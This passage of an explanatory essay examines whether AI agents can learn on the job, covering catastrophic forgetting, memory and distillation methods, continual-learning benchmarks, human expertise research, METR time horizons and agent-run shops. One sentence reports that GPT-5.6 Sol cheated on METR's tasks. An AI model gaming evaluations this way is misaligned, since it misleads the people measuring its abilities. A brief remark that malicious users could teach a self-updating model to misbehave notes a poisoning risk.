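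These results give Ana's view some support, because a learner that writes down a rule too early can lose the evidence needed to correct it. But rules of thumb could also work well in the games. In one long run of the king's game, Opus 5 compared the dishes the king had accepted and refused, and inferred a five-part condition. It then repeatedly scored 100 on menus it had never seen. As with the biased coin, the model needed to keep far less than the full record.

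Keeping a complete record was also practical here because it covered at most nine earlier attempts at a text game. An agent that works for months will collect far more than fits in its input, so it has to condense or discard some of the record.

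## Can an agent learn on the job and keep what it learns?

People keep getting better at a new job for months or years. A language model doesn't do this on its own after release, because its weights stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change its weights, and that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database. With continual learning, a model would keep learning after deployment and retain what it learns, without losing earlier abilities.

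### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Training a model on new material can erase older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and even a model with only two weights can show it. Suppose the model predicts how many minutes a clinic appointment will overrun by adding one weight if the patient is new and another if an interpreter is present. In January every patient is new and has an interpreter, and every appointment overruns by 20 minutes. Starting from zero, training raises both weights equally, to 10 and 10. In February the new patients come without interpreters and their appointments end on time. Training lowers the first weight to zero but leaves the second at 10, because February's records contain no interpreters. The model now predicts an overrun of 10 minutes for patients like January's, down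 from 20. Training on both months' records together would have produced weights of 0 and 20, which are right for both months.

Developers can keep a language model from forgetting by retraining it on all the old and new data, but that is slow and expensive. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three cheaper remedies. Replay mixes some old examples into the new training data. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The third adds capacity for each new skill. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged, though *Transformer* reports that it can't handle large changes of skill.

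Rich Sutton and David Silver argued that agents should learn mainly from their own actions. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They want to run a system with a trillion weights on 20 watts, which is still a long way off.

Even with a cure, developers might hesitate to let weights change after every conversation, since malicious users could then teach a model to misbehave.

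### The current input, notes and the weights

An agent can keep its experience in three places. The simplest is the current input, which can hold a complete record that the model can use immediately, but this takes a lot of memory. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reports that Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of input, while its weights hold only 0.075 bits for each token of its training text. A million tokens of input would therefore fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Newer designs compress the working memory, but an hour of video comes to about a million tokens, so months of work would exceed what most of them can hold.

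Written notes take up far less room, and people can read and correct them. But a note contains only what its writer noticed and could put into words, and the agent has to find it at the right moment. Notes can also appear in tasks where they don't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning (2026)* gives the example of a coding agent that learns a rule for repairing one kind of bug and then finds the rule in its instructions for repairing a different kind.

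Models can learn to handle notes better. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes a company experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a model to use a fixed set of notes. The model's accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the test, and the gains persisted when the notes changed. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), Shalev, Ding and Jamnik instead trained a model to write the notes. It read a second model's attempts at a few tasks and wrote new instructions for that model. Training rewarded instructions that improved the second model's results when it repeated those tasks. The trained writer then did better than an untrained one on most kinds of task it hadn't practised. In these tests, the second model attempted each task only once.

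Experience stored in the weights takes up no room in the input, and the agent doesn't have to look it up. But training takes computation, may cause forgetting, and produces changes that nobody can read. Giving each customer their own weights is also expensive. Patel (2026) estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when more than 2,400 conversations share the same weights at once. A large company might have that many, but a single user with a private version could get less than a hundredth of the efficiency. Small add-ons to the weights, such as LoRA, would reduce the problem.

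*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the method moved on to biology. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trained the model's weights on each new subject while using the model's previous version as a teacher, which limited how much the weights changed.

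The second test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Methods that rely on a teacher struggled, as one would expect, because a teacher that preserves old knowledge also preserves outdated facts. Reinforcement learning updated the facts best, though it was sensitive to errors in the rewards. An agent learning a new trade may therefore need a different method from one keeping up with a changing price list. Larger models may also benefit more from written instructions than the model tested here.

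### Must months on the job end up in the weights?

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast later that year. Dario Amodei had said in August that the problem was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought it needed no special solution, because larger systems would eventually behave as if they learned the way people do. Transformer reports all of these positions.

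The optimists' best argument is that a model could learn a job without any change to its weights if its input could hold six months of work. Employers often say that a new employee needs that long to become worth their salary.

Patel replied in June 2026 that this would take too much memory and that total recall is the wrong goal. People improve by keeping a few insights and intuitions and forgetting the details, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise. He also considers it wasteful that serving users takes between 30% and 50% of a leading developer's computing power without improving the model, even though it reveals which mistakes the model makes in real workplaces.

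Patel also rejects notes. In his analogy, a student who has never played the saxophone tries it, fails, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner. He argues that no matter how many students do this, their notes will never let a beginner play well on the first attempt.

The analogy works for skills the model lacks. But a language model that reads notes about a firm's accounting software already knows a lot about accounting and software, so it is more like an experienced saxophonist reading notes on an unfamiliar piece. Many lessons of a new job, such as which manager approves refunds, similarly build on skills the model already has.

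Patel acknowledges a difficulty with his own solution, which is that models learn quickly from their input but slowly through their weights. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to code, keeps training after release, but it learns only which suggestions people accept, and it learns this from over 400 million requests a day. A single firm produces far less experience than that. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests two ways round this. One is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model that has the record of its earlier work. In the other, which Patel calls dreaming, the model builds simulations of its workplace and practises in them. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside somebody for a week, get approval, and then train on what it learned.

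The disagreement continued in September 2026, when the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that current language models do not learn continuously. Reece (2026), a software developer, answered that their memory is now good enough to be "almost indistinguishable from learning". His coding agent had collected 7 megabytes of notes about his work, or roughly two million tokens. That is twice what DeepSeek-V4 accepts as input, so an agent with that many notes has to choose which to read.

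### Experience Distillation

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (July 2026), Gou, Tu and colleagues at Monash University and ByteDance tested Experience Distillation, a method for moving an agent's experience from its input into its weights. The agent first attempts the same task several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in its input. For example, an agent fixing a bug might fail twice because the program stores dates in an unusual format, then succeed on the third attempt.

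Two copies of the model then go back over the recording. The teacher copy has a condensed version of the whole record in its input and is prompted to reason at length. At each recorded moment, it writes what it would do next. Because the condensed record covers the dates, the teacher would check their format at the start of the first attempt, before editing anything. The student copy's input contains only what had happened up to that moment. Training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's decision, using the same penalty as pretraining.

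After each of the teacher's decisions, the training program moves on to the next moment of the real recording without carrying out the decision, so the method needs no trials beyond the original ones. The table gives the share of software tasks solved at the first attempt and the average score on the games.

| | 749 software tasks | Six text-adventure games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 18.5 |
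| Direct training on the recordings | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Record kept in the input, no training | 76.4% | 45.6 |

The student kept about 65% of the improvement on the software tasks and 93% on the games, without any reminders in its input. Direct training on the recordings hardly helped, probably because it teaches the model to repeat failed attempts as well as successful ones. Reinforcement learning did worse than the student, even though it used 9.6 times as many trials on the software tasks and 57 times as many on the games.

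These tests used the same tasks that the agent had practised. The software records also included a successful attempt, so the student may partly have memorised solutions. On 494 new software tasks, the trained model's success rate nearly doubled, from 4.62% to 8.84%, but it gained only about four points, compared with 46 on the practised tasks.

The breakdown of the new tasks is less encouraging for learning on the job. Success rose from 4.49% to 8.80% on tasks involving code or libraries the agent had already worked with, and from 4.72% to 8.87% on tasks from entirely unfamiliar projects. A person who has spent weeks in a codebase should find new work there easier than work elsewhere, but the trained model showed no such advantage.

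Gou and colleagues also repeated the cycle of practice and training five times on six games, and cleared the record after each cycle. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after 20 trials per game, so gains stored in the weights can build up. But every cycle used the same six games, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning a seventh would have made the agent worse at the first six.

Two of their other results bear on Patel's proposals. They tried on-policy distillation, the kind he favours, on two of the games, and it kept only 9.1% and 0.4% of the improvement. They suspect that a student without the record rarely reaches the good decisions, so the teacher has nothing useful to score. They also had a language model simulate how the game would respond to the teacher's decisions, which is like a simple version of dreaming. The student then kept an average of 57% of the improvement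 across five games, compared with 84% when the training used only real events, though better simulations might narrow that gap.

The method needs fewer trials but more computation. For the software tasks, the teacher generated almost three times as much text as the original recordings contained. When that text was only about a sixth as long as the recordings, the student kept just 32% of the improvement.

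A related method uses more trials to check the teacher's ideas. In *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the agent looks back over an attempt, picks out a bad step and writes a short lesson about it. The program restores the situation at that step, and the agent tries again with the lesson in view. The model then trains to make the new choice without the lesson. To limit forgetting, it also rehearses its successful attempts. On Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, adding this method raised the success rate by another eight percentage points after further reinforcement learning had stopped helping much. But like Agent Early Experience, it works only where the environment can be rewound.

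### How much do agents gain from earlier tasks?

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned anything along the way, because a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each agent twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. The gain is

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

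An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The test covers six fields: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, databases, sales forecasting and poker. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables have cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can look things up 15 times per question and scores more if it uses fewer look-ups, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

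| Where the agent keeps its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The developer's own coding harness | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| A notepad the model rewrites | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | – | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | – | 8.6% |

Even the best agent achieved only a quarter of its possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are several points wide. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the disease task, no agent worked out the underlying pattern, although experts had judged it learnable.

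The series contained at most tens of tasks (90 for radio monitoring), so the full history usually fitted into the input. Notes should matter more over a longer period. *SCLATE (2026)* describes a test over 30 simulated workdays, in which all ten models did better with any form of memory than with none. Extra memory software was less reliable, and did worse than the harness's own notes in 11 of 50 comparisons.

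A test can also fail to show differences between memory systems if its tasks have little in common. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built series of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. These series separated good memory systems from poor ones much more clearly than ordinary series, in which later tasks might not reuse anything. In the ordinary series, and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. A real job probably falls between the two kinds of series, with some tasks that repeat earlier work and others that only appear to.

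None of the agents in Continual Learning Bench updated its weights, so the test can't show whether Patel's remedy would do better. Its models also date from early 2026, but newer tests still find large gaps. *Continual Learning Exam (2026)*, published in October, has 120 office-style projects, each with five assignments that build on one another. Even with feedback and a chance to revise, the best of 17 agents completed only 47.67% of the assignments, though some of the failures may be due to hard assignments rather than poor learning. Also in October, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents (2026)* concluded that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, which is hard to reconcile with Douglas's prediction for 2026.

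## Which skills still take long experience, in people and in machines?

Ana's twenty years is roughly the time a person takes to grow up, so her claim rests on a belief about people. People learn much more from experience in some occupations than in others. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had mostly studied experts' mistakes and Klein their successes.

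The first condition is a regular environment, in which available signs reliably indicate what is happening or will happen next. A burning building probably shows signs of weakness before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn to sense the danger. A trader has no similar signs to learn, because a share price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. The second condition is enough practice, with good feedback, to learn the signs.

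Where both conditions hold, experience can produce impressive skill. Klein found that fire commanders seldom compared options. They thought of one plausible action, imagined how it would go, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They could do this because they had learned patterns from more than ten years of real and imagined fires.

When a condition isn't met, long experience can produce confidence without skill. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Some professions appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid,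 because he infected them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

Experts can also know more than they manage to apply. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge which of 861 patients were psychotic and which neurotic. The researcher then fitted a simple formula to predict each clinician's judgements. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case.

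### Sixteen weeks against ten years

Even where experience produces skill, learning may take longer than it has to. In an intensive care unit for newborns, some nurses could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before a blood test detected it. They couldn't say how at first, but researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. The researchers then wrote a course that taught those signs to new nurses.

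The US defence research agency DARPA tried something similar on a larger scale with its Digital Tutor, a 16-week program that trained new Navy recruits to maintain ships' computer networks. Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, compared twelve of the program's graduates with twelve graduates of a 35-week classroom course and twelve technicians who averaged 9.6 years in the fleet. Commanders had picked these technicians as especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults and about four hours finding security problems.

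| | Tutored recruits | Experienced technicians | Classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 16 weeks | 9.6 years | 35 weeks |
| Faults attempted | 140 | 100 | 87 |
| Faults solved | 104 (74%) | 52 (52%) | 33 (38%) |
| Harmful changes left behind, per attempt | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Score on the security exercise | 44.4% | 69.2% | 45.1% |

Each group had only four teams, so the tutored recruits' lower score than the experienced technicians on security could be due to chance, but their lead in repairing faults is too large for that. The faults were chosen from a collection of over 20,000 problems that technicians at sea had been unable to solve, which may have put the experienced technicians at a disadvantage. The course was also designed for this kind of work, so the result doesn't show that the recruits could have done every part of the technicians' job.

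The course designers first interviewed technicians known for their skill to learn which problems and insights had taught them the most. They hired 24 experts who were also good at one-on-one teaching, recorded them teaching the course, and built the program from the recordings. The recruits repaired real systems while the program tracked each step. It prompted them to explain their reasoning, seldom gave them the answer, and set harder problems for those who learned quickly. The designers had no suitable tutor for security and taught much of it by lecture, which may explain the weak result there.

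Suppose a fault occurs on a ship once every two years. A technician sees it five times in ten years and learns nothing new from much of the work in between. A tutor can set five versions of it in one week and discuss each attempt. The course saved time by removing the waiting and the routine repetition. It kept the feedback, and the recruits probably got more of it than they would have at sea. Fletcher and Morrison mention an earlier Air Force program, Sherlock, in which 20 to 25 hours of training improved people's diagnosis of rare, difficult faults about as much as four years on the job.

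### What an hour in a simulator is worth

Flight training offers a way to measure such savings. The transfer effectiveness ratio, which Yoon (2019) credits to the psychologist Stanley Roscoe, is

(*C* − *E*) / *S*

where *C* is the flying time a student needs without a simulator, *E* is the flying time needed with one, and *S* is the time spent in the simulator. A ratio of 1 means that an hour in the simulator replaces an hour in the air.

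In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple trainer and recorded how many hours each had flown before passing the private pilot's test.

| Hours in the trainer | Hours in the air | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the latest trainer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
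| 0 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved 5.16 hours of flying, or 1.72 hours per trainer hour. The next four saved only 1.64 more, or 0.41 per trainer hour. The trainer cost $16 an hour and the aircraft $22, so another hour in the trainer paid for itself only if it saved at least 16/22 = 0.73 hours in the air. After four to five hours in the trainer, further hours no longer saved that much. The averages leave out the students who failed, about 30% of the total.

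The first hours in the trainer thus saved a lot of flying, but the students who spent the most time in it still flew for nearly 38 hours. Better simulators can replace much more flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a pilot who already knows how to fly can now qualify on a new type of aircraft without having flown it. A simulator that teaches little can also be worthwhile if it is cheap to run. Orlansky and String (1977) found in *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training* that simulators cost between 5% and 20% as much to operate as aircraft. At 10%, an extra hour in the simulator pays for itself if it saves six minutes of flying.

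### Work that nobody can replay

The Digital Tutor and the flight trainer both depend on problems that can be set again. Machines need repeatable problems even more, because they learn much less from each attempt during training. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a task therefore has to be replayable as well as easy to grade. Patel's evidence is the slow progress of agents that operate ordinary websites. It's easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to use imitation sites instead, and Patel expects fast progress once AI can build good ones by itself.

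Patel doesn't see how anyone could build a copy of a business, a court case or an election. Each can take months or years to produce a result, and competitors and voters change during that time. Nobody can rerun one with a single decision changed, so it's hard to tell which decision mattered. He asks what training environment could give an AI Lyndon Johnson's political skill or Elon Musk's ability to build a rocket company.

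But people can't replay elections either. Johnson won the decisive primary of his 1948 Senate race by 87 votes, so a few dozen people voting differently could have made the same campaign an example of how to lose. Kahneman and Klein suspect that many leaders celebrated for trusting their instincts owe their success more to luck than to genius. If politicians do learn their trade, they probably learn most of it from quicker feedback, such as whether a crowd listens or a donor calls back, which a machine could also use.

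The number of trials needed to learn from final results alone is easy to work out. Suppose one way of running a business succeeds 50% of the time and another 55% of the time. A researcher wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of trials needed for each option is about

(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,560

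where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If each trial takes a year, a single agent needs 3,120 years to compare the two options. No human manager has learned such a thing from personal experience either.

A fleet of 10,000 agents could run all the trials in one year, if its operator pooled the results. That would be an advantage over people, who seldom see the full records of thousands of similar businesses. But the trials have to be comparable, and a recession that year would affect all of them. A fleet also can't run more trials than there are real occasions for. The US House of Representatives has 435 seats, so an adviser with one client in every race would need eight elections, spanning 14 years, to reach 3,120 trials.

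Large differences show up much sooner. About 90 trials of each option are enough to tell a 70% success rate from a 50% one. Long experience is therefore most needed for small improvements in work where results come late, cases are few, and no earlier sign predicts the outcome.

### Does month-long work need month-long training?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this problem central to a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She defined a task's effective horizon length as how much experience a model must process, on average, before it's clear whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, because the answer comes at once, but it might be months or years for running a company. Cotra considered values from one second to about 32 years, and in her model the computation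 needed for training rises in proportion to the horizon length. If training takes a billion graded episodes, they add up to 32 years of experience when each lasts a second and 83 million years when each lasts a month.

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A month of work is about 160 hours, and if a job consisted of 160 separate one-hour steps, an agent that got each step right 99.6% of the time would complete the whole job about half the time. It could learn every step in one-hour episodes, and it could be less accurate if it could also notice and repair its mistakes. But some mistakes take more than an hour to show up. A programmer may choose a database in the first week that turns out to be too slow in the fourth, and an agent that practised only on one-hour tasks would never see the consequences of that choice.

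The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert takes, and AI agents usually work several times faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results: four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

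Recent figures are much less certain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks available. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon uncertain. It was about 11 hours if METR counted the attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

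*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

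Models went from tasks of minutes to tasks of many hours in about three years, and no developer could have graded billions of day-long attempts, so probably not every long task needs equally long training. But METR tests finished models, so we can't tell from its figures how long the training episodes were. Its standard tasks also have clear goals and need no background knowledge, so METR compares a 12-hour task to 12 hours of work by a new hire, not by somebody who knows the project.

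Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October results came eight months after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at twelve hours. Success also depended on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

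In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap between forecast and reality is widening. He is right that tidy tasks are a poor guide to how long a real task an agent can manage. But agents are also improving at real work. Their success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

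Another METR measure compares agents' progress with people's as a project gets bigger. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% of speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents got better value than people on small budgets but fell behind on large ones, with the best agents losing their advantage at about $3,300. Much of the people's time had gone into ideas that failed, and choosing which idea to try next takes a kind of judgement that only a long project tests. The test used agents several months older than the current ones.

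### Agents that run shops

Running a vending machine is a small version of Patel's business example. In February 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model had some runs that went wrong, typically after the agent assumed a delivery had arrived before it had, and the agent often didn't recover. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a later version, which lasts a simulated year, with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

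Vending-Bench also shows that part of running a business can be replayed, since anyone can restart the simulated year. But the simulation has to be realistic about suppliers and customers, and real customers proved difficult. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and the shop lost money.

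In a second phase later that year, the shop mostly stopped losing money, although the agent had not spent years learning the trade. Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent better tools for tracking customers and stock, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. In effect, the company had given it written procedures that other businesses had learned from their own losses. A shop is an easy case for this approach because most of its problems are common and the owner can see within minutes of a sale whether the price covers the cost.

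### Out-talking the professionals

Persuasion is a harder test of the pessimistic view, because it seems to take years of dealing with people to learn, and winning an election or a court case depends on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in four experiments. In the first three, a persuader chatted by text with a stranger about a British policy question, and the stranger rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how many points the rating moved, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

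| Persuader | Relevant experience | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None required | 4.7 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.9 years of competition on average | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | The same, plus 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
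| AI models | – | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI models were general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, instructed to persuade by giving information. The models still beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

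In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's lead came from the length and speed of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. So its arguments were no better than theirs, but it matched them without years of competition. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

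The table also casts doubt on how much long experience helped here. The canvassers had held some 10,000 conversations, yet they did about as well as ordinary people whom the researchers had picked through a three-week tournament. The canvassers' experience was mostly in asking for donations, so some of it may not have carried over to arguing about policy by text. But if persuading strangers depends more on talent and facts than on long practice, AI's success at it is weak evidence about skills that do take long practice.

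It does weaken Patel's example of an election, because a campaign includes many tasks, some of which give quick results. A conversation with a voter lasts a few minutes, and a campaign can compare thousands of them in a day. But the choice of a central promise gets only one test, on election day, along with every other choice the candidate made.

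## How can anyone tell whether an agent's competence is real?

Long experience doesn't prove competence, as the canvassers' results suggest, and a test score can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose an agent plays five rounds of an unfamiliar office game and scores 80 out of 100 in the last. It may have known enough about offices to score 80 from the start, it may have worked out the rules as it played, or its developer may have trained it on hundreds of similar games. An agent that worked out the rules will probably cope when a real office changes its procedures, but one that has only practised such games may not.

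### Separating knowledge, learning and practice

The scores from the earlier rounds help tell these cases apart. An agent that scores 78, 80, 79, 80 and 80 knew nearly everything beforehand, while one that scores 20, 45, 60, 72 and 80 probably learned a lot. If a report gave only their peak scores, they would look the same. Peak scores can also make an agent seem to have learned when it hasn't. If an agent scores 40 or 80 at random, its best score in five rounds will be 80 about 97% of the time. Testers can check for this by running the same agent again with its memory wiped between rounds, as Continual Learning Bench does. They can also use strange rules and change the details between rounds, as Learn2Play Bench does, so that neither prior knowledge nor memorised moves help much.

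A real gain from experience may still be smaller than it seems. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents on a series of research tasks, with and without the material they had saved from earlier tasks. On average, all five made faster progress within a fixed budget when they kept this material, mainly because they reached a first working solution sooner. When the comparison started from that first solution and gave both versions the same number of attempts, only one agent kept a clear advantage. None did once the researchers also subtracted the quality of the first solution. Experience had given the agents a head start but had not made them better at improving a solution, and their final results did not consistently improve.

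Practice on similar tests is the hardest of the three to detect, because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. Keeping the test questions private isn't enough if the format is public, as the dispute over Opus 5 and ARC-AGI-3 showed. It helps to use several tests, some similar to the training and some less so. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a model on graded coding tasks and then gave it six other tests. The model improved by 4.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, one of the two tests most like its training. It also gained more than 14 points on each of two tests that used harnesses it had never trained with. One of these, SWE-Marathon, involves builds that take hours, unlike anything in the training, though the gain there was only four more solved tasks. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar harnesses, but all six tests were about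 working with software, so they can't show whether the model got better at anything else.

A score also depends on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, and adding to a harness can make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gave agents more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents in stages, without changing their weights. Some agents then failed tasks they had previously solved, and in the worst case performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%. Testers therefore need to report the harness with the score and test again when the harness changes. They should also report the cost, as ARC Prize does.

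Human scores need similar detail. According to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, people win 16% of games at the lowest difficulty of this card game, while an agent with a library of tactical rules won six games out of ten. This gap may overstate the agent's lead, because the human figure comes from players of unstated experience, and the better ones have probably moved on to harder levels. The agent's preparation may also have helped, since it won three games out of ten without any stored memory, but with so few games the difference could be chance.

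### What a fresh start hides

Most tests restore an agent's files and clear its memory after each task. This makes the scores easier to compare, because a mistake in one task can't spoil the next. But an agent in real use starts each task with whatever its earlier tasks left behind, including any mistakes.

Romain Froger and co-authors studied this difference by turning two existing tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks with no resets. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes GAIA2 as a test in which an assistant handles requests across email, calendar, messaging and shopping apps while new information keeps arriving. SWE-Bench Pro consists of programming tasks. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents became noticeably less reliable as conversation history, files and earlier errors accumulated. Good scores on separate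 tasks did not predict good results over a whole session. Froger and his co-authors then trained agents with reinforcement learning on sequences instead of single tasks, which made them more reliable, including on kinds of task that were not in the training.

In a robotics experiment, *CRONOS* (2026) also found that resets during training matter. It compared two versions of the robot-control model OpenVLA, one trained with frequent resets and the other with rare resets. They did about equally well on the first of four tasks in a row. On the second task, the version trained with frequent resets succeeded 26% of the time and the other 40%, a difference that testing only the first task would not have revealed.

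Agents might do worse late in a session simply because the later tasks are harder. *HandsOffBench* (December 2026) controls for this by giving agents some subtasks both inside a project and in isolation, scored the same way. Its 32 everyday projects can take thousands of steps, and later stages depend on earlier decisions. Agents did substantially worse on the same subtasks when they were part of a project. The best model completed 38.5% of all subtasks with a full harness, and no agent finished a whole project.

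Multiplying success rates from isolated tests gives too optimistic a forecast when an agent does worse inside a project. If an agent completes each of ten subtasks 90% of the time in isolation but 80% of the time inside the project, the forecast for completing all ten is 35%, but the actual chance is 11%.

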